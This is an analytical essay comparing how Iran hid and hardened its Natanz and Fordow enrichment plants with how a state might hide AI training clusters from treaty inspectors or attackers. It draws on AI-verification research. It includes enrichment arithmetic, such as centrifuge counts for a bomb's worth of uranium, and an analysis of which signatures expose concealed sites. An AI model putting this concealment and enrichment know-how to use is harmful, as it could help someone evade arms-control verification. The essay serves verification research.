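# Iran's Fordow and Natanz enrichment halls compared with AI training clusters as hidden targets

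## Centrifuge plants, training clusters and three ways of hiding them

Iran built its Natanz uranium enrichment plant in a buried hall and its Fordow plant inside a mountain. It kept both secret for years, until the world learned of Natanz in 2002 and Fordow in 2009. Governments might one day agree to limit the training of powerful AI systems, or one might threaten to stop a rival's AI project by force. Either plan depends on knowing where a rival's computers are, so it matters whether a state could hide a large AI data center as Iran hid its centrifuges.

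Centrifuge plants and AI training clusters are both halls full of near-identical machines that run around the clock, and both have harmless uses as well as dangerous ones. They differ enormously in how much electricity they need, and much of the comparison depends on that difference.

### What a centrifuge plant does

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, with about 0.7 percent of the lighter uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent, and bomb makers have in practice used at least 90 percent. Because the two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, a plant has to separate them using their difference in weight, which is little more than 1 percent.

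A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning cylinder that enriches uranium in the form of a gas, uranium hexafluoride. The spin pushes the heavier molecules toward the wall while the lighter ones stay nearer the axis, and the machine draws off one slightly enriched stream and one slightly depleted stream. Because a single machine achieves very little, engineers pipe many of them together into a cascade, in which each stage enriches the uranium further. The room or tunnel that holds the cascades is called the enrichment hall.

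The separative work unit, or SWU, is the standard measure of how much enriching a machine or plant does. It measures effort, not the weight of uranium. The work required depends on how enriched the product is and how much uranium-235 the operator leaves in the depleted stream. A kilogram of uranium in which a fraction x is uranium-235 has a "value" of V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x)). The separative work is the total value of the product and depleted uranium minus the value of the uranium fed in.

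In *Uranium Enrichment*, Makhijani, Chalmers and Smith (2004) worked out what this means for a reactor and for a bomb. The table gives their figures, and the reactor's fuel weight, machine count and power draw are calculated from them.

| | One year of fuel for a 1,000-megawatt reactor | One bomb of the Hiroshima type |
|---|---|---|
| Share of uranium-235 | 3.6 percent | 90 percent |
| Enriched uranium | about 21,000–22,000 kg | about 60 kg |
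| Work per kilogram | 4.5–5.7 SWU | 193–228 SWU |
| Total work | 100,000–120,000 SWU | 11,600–13,600 SWU |
| Centrifuges running for one year, at 2–4 SWU each | 25,000–60,000 | 3,000–7,000 |
| Average power for the enrichment | about 570–820 kW | under 100 kW |

Weapon-grade uranium takes around 40 times as much work per kilogram to enrich as reactor fuel, but a power reactor needs some 350 times as many kilograms a year as a Hiroshima-type bomb contains. A plant big enough to fuel one reactor could therefore make the uranium for eight such bombs a year. Modern bomb designs need only 20 to 25 kilograms each, so 1,000 to 3,000 centrifuges are enough to make the uranium for one a year.

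Enriching natural uranium to 3.6 percent takes about two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90 percent, because this stage removes most of the unwanted material, reducing about 219 kilograms of uranium to about 27. A stock of reactor fuel therefore greatly shortens the work of making bomb material. Makhijani and colleagues calculate that 1.6 tonnes of this fuel, less than a tenth of what a large reactor uses in a year, would yield one Hiroshima-type bomb after further enrichment.

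Enrichment used to be harder to hide. The older method, gaseous diffusion, pumps the gas through thousands of porous barriers and uses 2,400 to 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU, compared with 50 to 60 for centrifuges. The diffusion plant that the United States built at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War was the largest industrial building in the world at the time. Centrifuges made militarily useful enrichment possible with the electricity supply of a modest commercial building.

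### What a training cluster does

Training is the computation that creates an AI model. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists data, algorithms and computing hardware as its three ingredients. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but the hardware is bulky and expensive. Nearly all the hardware that matters for large models consists of accelerators, which are chips specialized for AI computation, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend series. Because these chips vary widely in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the AI computing power of one H100. A training cluster is a set of accelerators networked closely enough to train one model together.

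The computation in a training run is the number of chips, times the peak speed of each chip, times the fraction of that speed the software achieves, times the number of seconds. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second in the arithmetic used for training. If 5,000 of them run at 40 percent of peak for 90 days, they perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful systems of that time at about 10^25. The leading developers have since moved well beyond this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts the scale of frontier development at roughly hundreds of thousands of chips as of early 2025.

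Every chip needs power for as long as it runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that a data center with 5,000 H100s requires about 6 megawatts. Such estimates vary with what the analyst includes, so it is more useful to compare sites by facility power, which is all the electricity a site draws, including cooling and losses.

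Machines and time can substitute for each other in a training cluster, as they do in a centrifuge plant. Half the chips can do the same training run in twice the time, much as half the centrifuges can enrich the same uranium in two years instead of one. But while physics fixes the separative work needed to produce a given quantity of weapon-grade uranium, the computation needed to train an AI model of a given ability keeps falling as algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about threefold improvement per year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later. An agreement meant to prevent a particular capability by setting a threshold in chips would have to keep lowering that threshold.

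An enrichment plant also produces enriched uranium, a radioactive material that somebody has to store and an inspector can weigh. A training cluster produces a file, so if outsiders miss the cluster while it is running, they have much less to find afterward.

### Hiding existence, hiding contents, and hardening

People call a site "hidden" in three senses. A state can hide the site's existence, so that outsiders do not know anything is there. It can also hide the contents of a building that outsiders know about, so that they cannot tell what it holds or does. Finally, people may call a site hidden when it is hardened, meaning protected against attack, for instance with rock or concrete, which requires no secrecy.

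Inspectors can know that a site exists without knowing everything it contains, as happened in Iraq. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recounts that Iraq ran its secret weapons program in buildings next to facilities it had declared to inspectors. The inspectors visited those sites but missed the program, which came to light only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

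For AI, the harder problem may well be determining what happens inside a facility. Harack and colleagues point out that satellite images show a data center's rough scale, and other sources may indicate what hardware it holds, but the same chips can run very different computations. Enrichment poses a similar problem, since operators can rearrange reactor-fuel centrifuges to make weapon-grade uranium, but an inspector can sample the uranium and measure its enrichment.

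A treaty inspector needs to know whether a site exists and what it contains. Hardening is mostly irrelevant to an inspector who has the right to enter, so a deep tunnel can be perfectly good for inspection if its location is known. An attacker also has to know that the site exists, and enough about its contents to think it worth hitting, but whether an attack succeeds may then depend entirely on the thickness of the rock.

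It also matters who a site is hidden from. An intelligence agency may know of a site but stay quiet to protect its sources, a problem Harack and colleagues call the disclosure dilemma. Inspectors then remain unaware of the site, while a potential attacker knows where it is.

An honest declaration creates the reverse problem, because a list that helps inspectors could also help an attacker choose targets. Harack and colleagues expect armed forces to resist revealing where all their chips are. Baker and colleagues are less worried, noting that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. They suggest deterrence and shielding as remedies. The precedent seems weaker for most other states, because both superpowers could have retaliated for an attack on those bases. Shielding is the more general remedy, because a government confident that its data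 centers could survive a strike has less to lose by declaring them.

### Measures for comparing the sites

A signature is anything about a site that an outsider can observe. Wasil and colleagues list several that could expose an unauthorized data center: heat, specialized cooling units, power consumption, and the customs and financial records of hardware purchases. They also distinguish methods a state can use alone, such as satellites and trade data analysis, from inspections, which need the other side's consent. Five measures drawn from this literature and the nuclear cases apply equally to a centrifuge hall and a training cluster.

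- Facility power, because a site needs power lines, transformers or generators in proportion to its demand.
- Floor area, which limits how many machines fit and, underground, sets how much rock the builders have to remove.
- Heat. Almost all the electricity that enters either kind of site ends up as heat, and the operator has to put it somewhere.
- Supply chain: which parts the state can make itself, which it must buy, and who might notice the purchases.
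- How outsiders found the site. This is a check on the other measures, since a signature that could have exposed a site in theory may have had nothing to do with its actual discovery.

None of these is decisive alone. Wasil and colleagues, for example, call infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centers, but Makhijani and colleagues were more cautious about using heat to find enrichment plants. They thought that outsiders could detect the heat of a diffusion plant if its capacity was well above 100,000 SWU per year, a level that requires a steady draw of about 27 megawatts. But they expected the signal to be useful mainly for confirming that a known plant was operating, because many ordinary industrial processes also give off a great deal of heat.

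Power data is similarly weak for identifying smaller clusters. Running 5,000 H100s takes 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and they conclude that power would be a poor way to pick out clusters of 5,000 H100s. Their argument has little bearing on sites that draw hundreds of megawatts.

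### What AI researchers take from nuclear inspection

The comparison with nuclear weapons comes mainly from researchers asking whether an AI treaty could be enforced. Baker, who did most of the 2023 study as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, chose the nuclear case because no other field has as much experience with intrusive international checks, and because some of the difficulties look the same. Both kinds of treaty would have to bind companies as well as governments, protect secrets, and count dual-use items across a whole country. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have already managed.

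The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects the nuclear material and facilities that states declare. Its standard agreements, which date from the 1970s, gave it little power to look for undeclared sites, those a state should have reported but did not. Some negotiators had assumed that national intelligence agencies would find secret plants, and others that most states could never build the full set of facilities on their own. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities under these agreements, and Baker finds that the IAEA's safeguards did not catch them.

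After the failure in Iraq, the IAEA negotiated the Additional Protocol, a stronger arrangement that states can adopt on top of the standard agreement. Someone first has to suspect a location, and the agency depends mainly on voluntary tips from national intelligence services for this because it has no comprehensive search process of its own. Inspectors can then demand access to almost any location in the country and wipe surfaces with a cloth to pick up stray particles of uranium or plutonium.

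Baker reports no known major failure under the Additional Protocol, which is encouraging, but the sample is tiny. Iran is the only state known to have pursued nuclear weapons while applying the protocol, and inspectors there found unexplained uranium particles at three suspected sites. Baker acknowledges that a well-hidden plant would not appear in the record.

The later AI reports borrow the structure of this system. Baker and colleagues started from an IAEA framework and divided the task into checking that declared uses of computing power comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared ones. For the second task, their main technical proposal is to track chips from factory to destruction, backed by whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They do not rely on searching for buildings, and use satellite images, inspections of suspect sites and IAEA-style checks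 of floor plans for hidden rooms only as supplements.

Scher and Thiergart argue that governments should treat AI chips about as seriously as nuclear materials. They accept that a search for secret data centers might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered, but they would not make a treaty depend on it. Harack and colleagues explain that tracking chips helps because it is hard to prove that a secret site does not exist. If the total number of chips is known, each one that inspectors can account for reduces what a secret site could contain.

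This uses the strongest part of nuclear inspection to make up for the weakest. Baker finds that over some fifty years no state tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from a facility under IAEA safeguards. But such accounting needs a reliable starting inventory, and Scher and Thiergart note that millions of AI chips were already in circulation without any central register that they knew of. A missing chip is also harder to recover than missing uranium, because it emits no telltale radiation and looks like any other computer equipment from a distance.

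## Natanz: a large buried plant exposed before it ran

The IAEA's uranium accounting could not have detected Natanz during construction, because the plant had no uranium yet. Under its agreement with the agency, Iran also did not have to report a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The site is in central Iran, about 40 kilometers southeast of Kashan. Iran planned two enrichment plants there, a pilot plant above ground with about 1,000 centrifuges and a commercial plant below ground with more than 50,000. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004), construction began in 2001. The Iranian opposition group that exposed the site put the start in 2000.

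### A pit open to the sky

Iran built the underground halls by cut-and-cover, which means digging an open pit, putting up a concrete building inside it, adding a roof and piling earth on top. The method suits very wide halls because crews don't have to support rock overhead while they dig. But it makes a site harder to hide, because satellites can see the excavation until the earth goes back. The three underground buildings at Natanz cover about 72,000 square meters in total. At a depth of 8 meters, the crews would have had to remove nearly 600,000 cubic meters of earth.

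Albright and Hinderstein (2003), in *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz*, compared satellite pictures from September 2002 and February 2003. The earlier picture shows the very thick walls of the halls and a road leading down into the excavation. By February, the smallest building had most of its roof, cranes and cement trucks were working on top of the two halls, and much of the road was underground. UPI (April 2006) reported that Albright saw earth covering both halls in newer pictures, and steamrollers laying a gray material, possibly cement. Anyone with a good satellite and a reason to look there could have followed the work for years.

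Iran could not hide the pit, but it could lie about its purpose. In *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects*, Jafarzadeh (2002) said the site was officially part of a project to fight the spread of deserts. A front company in Tehran handled its dealings. The secrecy caused friction with local officials, who could see a huge building site and wanted to know about it. By his account, the Kashan governor's office quarreled with Iran's atomic energy organization over the lack of information, and a visiting deputy governor of the province could not get in.

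### From the press conference to the inspectors' visit

Jafarzadeh spoke for the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group opposed to the Iranian government, at a press conference in Washington on August 14, 2002. He placed the plant on a stretch of the old Kashan–Natanz highway near a particular village, and named the two construction companies and the head of the project. But the group misidentified the plant. Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002), a news report from the next day, described it as a nuclear fuel production plant and research laboratory, and in December the group was still calling it a fuel production site.

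At the IAEA's annual conference in September, its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked Iran's vice president whether the reports were true. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), the vice president gave some information about Iran's plans and agreed to a visit. The two sides had October in mind, but the visit slipped to December and then, at Iran's request, to February. Iran was entitled to delay because its existing agreements did not require it to open the site to inspectors.

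David Albright and Corey Hinderstein at the Institute for Science and International Security, a small research group in Washington, used the opposition group's rough directions to search a commercial satellite company's archive for the site. They found a picture taken on September 16, a month after the press conference. In December the Institute for Science and International Security (2002) published it with a picture of a second secret site, at Arak. Its analysts thought Natanz was unlikely to be a fuel fabrication plant and might well be a uranium enrichment plant, in which case it most likely used gas centrifuges.

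The analysts identified Arak as a heavy-water plant from a satellite picture alone, because such a plant needs tall processing towers. The opposition group reported that the ones at Arak were 48 meters high. A centrifuge plant has no comparable feature. Its machines stand in rows inside plain buildings, and the assembly buildings above ground at Natanz had no roof exhausts or skylights that might have hinted at their use. The institute therefore relied on "other sources" as well as the picture. Albright recalled in FDD's *Assessing the U.S. Strikes on Iranian Nuclear Facilities* (2025) that Arak had been quick to find, while Natanz had taken some work. He also said that his group had already been looking for an Iranian centrifuge plant for a couple of years, so it had a good idea of what a large unexplained building might be.

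ElBaradei finally visited on February 21, 2003, and Iran declared both enrichment plants to the IAEA during the visit. Iranian officials told him that workers had installed more than 100 of the pilot plant's centrifuge casings. Albright and Hinderstein report about 160 centrifuges running in a cascade without uranium, and parts for another 1,000. The buried halls were still under construction, and Iran did not plan to install centrifuges in them until early 2005. Even so, the Arms Control Association reported that ElBaradei found Natanz more advanced than the agency had realized. After six months of public attention and a good satellite picture, outsiders knew roughly what the site was but not how far the work inside had progressed.

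### What Western intelligence already knew

Who discovered Natanz is still in dispute. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, argued against crediting the opposition group with the discovery in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006). His main evidence is a December 2002 article by Mark Hibbs, a reporter for a nuclear trade newsletter. Hibbs's sources told him that American analysts, using reconnaissance images and information about Iran's purchases, had been growing more confident for about a year that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Around mid-2002, the United States gave the IAEA the exact coordinates, and a few agency staff began checking commercial satellite pictures.

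Lewis thinks someone then leaked part of this to the opposition group, which got the details wrong. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* mentions another widely held belief, that the evidence came from Israeli intelligence. Either would explain why the group identified the right site but was wrong about its purpose. But the group also knew about the building contractors and the row with the governor's office, which suggests it had informants in Iran too, whoever supplied the location.

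The American government had its own reasons to insist that it had known. In early 2004 David Kay, who had led the CIA's search for illicit weapons in Iraq, said that the revelations about Iran had surprised the agency. George Tenet, its director, denied this, and the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Chief Saw No Imminent Threat in Iraq* reported that Kay stood by his statement. Tenet's denial is weak evidence by itself, since he was defending the agency after its failure in Iraq. Hibbs's article is stronger evidence because he published it over a year before their dispute, and Lewis adds that ElBaradei confirmed the timing of the American briefing.

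The IAEA's official chronology mentions only the media reports of August 2002. The agency may have received no earlier briefing, or it may have omitted one to protect the source. American intelligence probably knew of Natanz before the public did, perhaps from late 2001. If so, Iran hid the site from its most capable adversary for a year or two at most, and possibly for only a few months of heavy construction.

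Hibbs's sources credited procurement information as well as satellite images, and nobody has published the order in which the clues arrived, so satellites may not have found Natanz unaided. Habib (2007), in *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, noted that commercial images with 1-meter resolution show plenty of detail at a known centrifuge plant, but that an analyst first needs other information about where to look. He used Natanz as his example and credited the opposition group with the location. If Hibbs was right, Habib named the wrong informant, but Natanz still fits his point about needing a lead.

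### Floor area and machines

Published measurements of the halls differ. Albright and Hinderstein estimated in 2003 that each hall measured about 190 by 170 meters, or 32,000 square meters, with a 7,700-square-meter service building next to them. The Carnegie Endowment (2003) gave 60,000 square meters for the two halls together. In 2006, Albright gave smaller dimensions of about 146 by 155 meters per hall, or about 45,000 square meters for both. The 2003 dimensions include the walls, but walls a little over 2 meters thick would explain only a few meters of the difference. A range of 45,000 to 65,000 square meters for both halls seems safe.

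*Iran's Natanz Tunnel Complex* (Albright, Burkhard and Hannah, 2022) puts the halls only 8 meters below ground, far shallower than Fordow or the newer tunnels in the mountains south of the site. The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an opposition group, had given the same depth in *Information on Two Top Secret Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime* (2002), along with 2.5 meters of protective concrete. The group's description of the building was much more accurate than its description of the plant's purpose.

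Iran's plan for more than 50,000 centrifuges fits this space. Albright and Hinderstein estimated that it could hold about 50,000, allowing roughly 1 square meter of floor per machine. The layout Iran later adopted gives a similar total. According to Albright (2007), Iran began installing about 3,000 centrifuges underground in January 2007, arranged as 18 cascades of 164 machines, and the halls had room for 17 or 18 groups of that size. Iran never came close to filling the halls. Albright put the number of centrifuges there at about 15,000 just before the bombing of June 2025, most of them more advanced than the original type.

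The machines also did less work than outsiders expected. Albright and Hinderstein assumed up to 5 SWU per machine per year, which would have given a full plant of 50,000 centrifuges 250,000 SWU a year, enough for two large reactors. Barzashka and Oelrich, writing in Nuclear Engineering International, later used the IAEA's records of uranium entering and leaving the cascades to calculate that the machines were achieving 0.44 SWU each per year. At that rate, the full plant would produce 22,000 SWU a year, about a fifth of what one large reactor needs but more than enough for a Hiroshima-type bomb every year.

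### Power, cooling and ventilation

The IAEA and the expert studies of the halls give no electricity figure for Natanz, so this estimate is based on the power each centrifuge uses. Habib gives 200 watts for a P-2, a Pakistani centrifuge whose rotor rim moves at 500 meters per second. Most of Iran's early machines were slower P-1s, with a rim speed of about 350 meters per second. If losses rise with the square of the speed, a P-1 needs about half as much power, or 100 watts. Adding 50 percent to the P-2 figure for cooling, ventilation and electrical losses gives an upper figure of 300 watts. Both adjustments are rough assumptions. Multiplying the number of centrifuges by 100 and by 300 watts gives the range for each stage.

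| Stage | Centrifuges | Estimated facility power |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot plant, October 2003 | 164 | 16–49 kW |
| First underground group, from 2007 | about 3,000 | 0.3–0.9 MW |
| Natanz before the 2025 bombing | about 15,000 | 1.5–4.5 MW |
| Original plan | 50,000 | 5–15 MW |

The true figures could be lower. At the 50 to 60 kilowatt-hours per SWU that Makhijani and colleagues give for centrifuges, a plant doing 250,000 SWU a year would average only 1.4 to 1.7 megawatts. But Habib's figure for the P-2 is about 350 kilowatt-hours per SWU, and the Iranian machines were less productive than the P-2, so the estimate from watts per machine is probably more accurate. Even the upper end of that estimate is modest for a plant with several hectares of floor space.

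The plant's electrical equipment was easier to see than its underground halls. Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programs, lists a substation, a main power supply building and back-up generators, all of which Israel destroyed in June 2025. The centrifuges were under thick concrete and several meters of earth, but the electrical equipment they depended on lacked the same protection.

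The cooling system of a full plant would have had to remove about 5 to 15 megawatts of heat, or roughly 80 to 250 watts per square meter over 60,000 square meters. Albright and Hinderstein could see air-conditioning units above ground, one system for every two buildings in the assembly and pilot area. They expected the smaller underground building to provide services for the halls. They noted that such a plant also needs structures for fresh air, exhaust air, electricity and water, but they could not match those functions to particular structures in the pictures.

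None of this helped anyone find Natanz, because in August 2002 no enrichment was under way to produce heat or draw power. It might not have helped much later either, since even the completed plant would probably have stayed below the roughly 27 megawatts that Makhijani and colleagues treated as a minimum for detecting a plant by its heat. Habib adds that the gas in a centrifuge plant is below atmospheric pressure, so leaks tend to draw air in and little uranium escapes. The motors give off a faint magnetic signal that 8 meters of soil would barely weaken. But he calculated that to detect 10,000 centrifuges, a sensor would have to be within about 3 kilometers at best if the motors were unshielded, and within a couple of hundred meters if they had aluminum casings 1 centimeter thick. Those distances are too short for finding a plant whose location is unknown.

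### How much of its life Natanz spent hidden

Iran kept Natanz secret from the public for one to two years, from the start of construction until a press conference exposed it in August 2002. For the next six months, outsiders knew the location and suspected the purpose, while Iran put off the visit that would settle the question. Natanz has been a declared site since February 2003. Iran first fed uranium gas into a centrifuge there on June 25, 2003, ten months after the press conference, so it never enriched uranium at Natanz while the site was secret. Iran did not install the first large group of centrifuges in the buried halls until 2007, more than four years after the site was exposed.

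For most of its life, Natanz was a hardened site that everyone knew about. IAEA inspectors visited it three times between March and early June 2003, checked the design and wiped surfaces to test for uranium particles. Their later records let Barzashka and Oelrich calculate the output of the centrifuges. When Iranian technicians removed IAEA seals and restarted work in January 2006, outsiders knew within days. The same week, the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite Photo Shows Activity at Iran Nuclear Plant* described a picture of seven new buildings under construction. Inspectors' access widened in 2016 and narrowed from 2021, but the plant's existence was no longer in question.

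Whether Iran meant to keep Natanz secret for longer is harder to establish. The day after the satellite pictures appeared, Boucher (2002), in *Briefing by Spokesperson Richard Boucher on Developments in Iran's Nuclear Program*, gave the American government's view that Iran had probably never intended to declare the plant, citing the effort to bury it. But a government would also bury a declared plant if it expected someone to bomb it, and Albright and Hinderstein thought protection from air attack was the most likely reason for the burial. The 180-day rule complicates the question further. Iran first used uranium in the pilot plant in June 2003, so the deadline for declaring that plant would have been late December 2002, only four months after the exposure. Iran could have waited much longer to declare the buried halls, which were due to receive centrifuges in early 2005. It gave up that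 option in February 2003, when it agreed to report new plants as soon as it decided to build them.

Iran's conduct elsewhere in the program makes an innocent explanation hard to accept. Its engineers had been testing centrifuges since 1995 at a Tehran workshop owned by the Kalaye Electric Company, apparently the firm Jafarzadeh had named as the front company for Natanz. They first fed uranium gas into a centrifuge there in 1999. In February 2003 Iran told the IAEA that the work had never involved nuclear material. It then refused to let inspectors take samples, moved the equipment to another company's premises and renovated part of the workshop to keep inspectors from detecting uranium. Iran did not promise a full account of its nuclear activities until that October.

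The workshop used at most 19 centrifuges with uranium, and it stayed out of public view for about seven years, several times as long as the large pit at Natanz. Albright and Hinderstein concluded in March 2003 that a country able to equip a plant the size of Natanz could also make a few thousand extra centrifuges for a second, secret plant. They calculated that a plant with a capacity of 10,000 SWU a year could make enough highly enriched uranium for three weapons annually, and warned that finding such a plant would require far broader inspection rights than Iran had so far granted.

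## Fordow: a small plant inside a mountain

Crews had probably already started digging a second, secret plant when Albright and Hinderstein warned in March 2003 that Iran could equip one. The plant lies inside a mountain about 20 kilometers north of the city of Qom, on a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force separate from Iran's regular army. Iran told the IAEA about the plant in September 2009 and calls it the Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant.

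### Two accounts of how the project began

Iran says the tunnels are older than the enrichment project. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), Iran said that it had prepared protected sites for various organizations because of growing threats of attack. Its atomic energy organization asked for one so that enrichment could continue if Natanz were bombed. It received Fordow in the second half of 2007, and work on the enrichment plant began then.

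The IAEA had bought commercial satellite pictures that showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006 onward. The pictures are consistent with Iran's account, since the early digging could have been for something else. But several governments told the agency that design work on the enrichment plant had started in 2006, while Iran said it didn't have the site until 2007.

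Much stronger evidence came in early 2018, when Israel seized an archive in Tehran containing many documents about Iran's past nuclear weapons work. Albright, Pabian and Stricker (2019), in *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir*, studied the documents about Fordow. They matched a photograph of support buildings to satellite images of the site and dated the photograph to 2004 or earlier. The tunnel drawings in the archive match the real entrances. A schedule from the first half of 2002 shows work on an enrichment plant starting in September 2001 and ending in March 2004, though Iran had completed none of it when the schedule was written. The plant was part of the Amad Plan, Iran's secret program to build nuclear weapons.

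Israel chose which documents to show, and Albright knew some of them only from what Israeli officials told him. But the photograph and the drawings match features that satellites recorded independently, so it seems very likely that Iran planned Fordow as an enrichment plant well before 2007. The years in between are less clear. Pictures from June 2004 and March 2005 show the same two covered tunnel entrances and the same pile of excavated rock, which suggests that work paused. Iran reorganized its weapons program in 2003, and the military later handed Fordow to the atomic energy organization. That handover may really have happened in 2007, even if the enrichment project began earlier.

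### How foreign agencies worked out what it was

American intelligence was looking for a plant like this. An official explained why in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009). Inspectors would notice if Iran tried to make weapon-grade uranium at Natanz, and expelling them would reveal its intentions, so the obvious course for a government that wanted the option of a bomb was to build another plant in secret.

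Albright and colleagues report that the United States, Britain, France and Israel had known about the Fordow tunnels for many years but could not agree on what they were for, and called the place an "enigma site." In late 2007, one of the four became more suspicious after seeing work at the site in satellite pictures. Another then gathered more information, probably from human sources. The four became highly confident that the tunnels would hold centrifuges only in early 2009, after learning that Iran was installing equipment such as cascade piping.

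American officials have described the process as more certain than this. A White House official told reporters in 2009 that the government had known the site's intended use from the beginning. Dan Caine, the top American military officer, said in the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Gen. Dan Caine credits members* (2025) that two officers assigned to study Fordow knew its purpose "from the very first days." But the first of them started in 2009, when the evidence was already strong, and Caine was speaking just after the United States had bombed the plant. The account of a long disagreement seems more believable, especially because the White House official also said the administration hadn't exposed the site sooner because a tunnel at an early stage of construction could have had many uses.

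Caine said the officers studied the excavation, discarded rock, building materials, ventilation and exhaust shafts, electrical systems, and the equipment going in and out. A picture from June 2008 already showed the main exhaust shaft with a ventilation shaft on either side. Nearly everything the officers studied was a sign of construction, which an observer can see before a plant uses significant power.

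By the summer of 2009 the United States, Britain and France were preparing a joint briefing for the IAEA. They then learned that Iran knew the plant was no longer secret. On Monday, September 21, Iran sent the agency a short letter about a new pilot plant for enriching uranium to 5 percent. The three governments briefed the IAEA in Vienna on Thursday, and on Friday their leaders announced the discovery at a summit in Pittsburgh. In the White House's *Statements by President Obama, French President Sarkozy, and British Prime Minister Brown* (2009), Obama said Iran had been building the plant for several years.

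Sahimi (2009), in *Has Iran Violated Its Nuclear Safeguards Obligations?*, doubted that fear of exposure prompted the letter, because he thought Iran's leaders could hardly have believed that their work was invisible to American satellites. He suspected that hardliners disclosed the plant to rally the country against a foreign threat before nuclear talks on October 1. But Iran could have assumed that satellites saw the tunnels and still hoped that nobody knew their purpose, so his objection doesn't rule out the American explanation.

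### When Iran had to declare the plant

Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, said his government deserved praise for reporting the plant so early. Crail's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed* reports that he argued that the rules required six months' notice before uranium gas entered a plant, and that Iran had given 18 months. He was describing the old 180-day rule, which Iran had replaced in February 2003 with the stricter modified Code 3.1, which requires notice once a country decides to build. In March 2007 Iran announced that it was returning to the old rule, but the IAEA replied that Iran could not do so alone.

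Iran argued in its defense that its parliament had never ratified the change. Acton (2009), in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility*, called this absurd. Parliament had ratified Iran's main safeguards agreement, but not the technical arrangements under it, which contain the reporting rule. Iran had also amended those arrangements several times as Natanz grew, without asking parliament. Sahimi answered that Iran's constitution since the 1979 revolution requires parliament to approve such agreements, and that Iran had followed the stricter rule only voluntarily. He did not address the Natanz amendments, which seem to me the hardest fact for Iran to explain.

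Sahimi thought that Iran broke the rule only if it decided to build between February 2003 and March 2007. The IAEA disagreed about decisions made after March 2007, finding that Iran was in breach even if it decided in late 2007, as it claimed. The archive shows that Iran lied about when the project began, but it also places the original decision before Iran accepted the stricter rule, which Sahimi would not count as a violation. This would be a weak defense, because the stricter rule also requires a state to supply design information as construction proceeds.

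Under the old rule, a state can legally finish an entire enrichment plant in secret, and inspectors who find the building cannot show a violation until uranium is due to arrive. The stricter rule makes an unreported plant a violation during construction, when satellites can see more.

### Hall, power and cooling

Five tunnels lead into the mountain. The main halls are an estimated 80 to 90 meters underground, according to Cotovio and Lendon's *Built inside a mountain and hardened against bunker-busting bombs*. That is about ten times as deep as the halls at Natanz. The archive's drawings show a hall 250 meters long and 13 meters wide, and traps in the tunnels to catch blast and debris if a bomb hits an entrance.

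Those dimensions give about 3,250 square meters, or 5 to 7 percent of the floor area of the two Natanz halls. Assuming the hall is 6 meters high, crews removed about 20,000 cubic meters of rock for it, plus whatever came out of the access tunnels. Natanz required nearly 600,000 cubic meters of digging. Tunneling also leaves no open pit, but the rock removed at Fordow made a pile that was visible from space.

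Inspectors first entered the plant on October 26, 2009, and confirmed a plan for 16 cascades with about 3,000 centrifuges. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant (FFEP)* describes two halls of eight cascades each. An early layout in the archive has 18 cascades, each 2 meters wide and 21 meters long, and each with an estimated 168 machines. Iran eventually used cascades of 174, so 16 of them hold 2,784 centrifuges. The halls have a little over 1 square meter of space per machine, about the same as at Natanz.

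There is no published figure for the plant's electricity use. At the 100 to 300 watts per machine assumed for Natanz, 3,000 centrifuges would need 0.3 to 0.9 megawatts, about what 300 to 800 American homes use. The heat would be 90 to 280 watts per square meter of hall. The IAEA inspectors saw a utilities building with transformers and water chillers. They also saw water pipes and electrical cables that workers had laid but not yet connected. Although the machines are under rock, the ventilation shafts have to open at the surface.

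Fordow could be compact partly because it relied on Natanz. Iran said that some of Fordow's equipment came from Natanz, and that Natanz would assemble Fordow's centrifuges and decontaminate its equipment. This saved space in the mountain but tied a secret plant to a site that inspectors visited regularly.

### Why so small a plant gives little away

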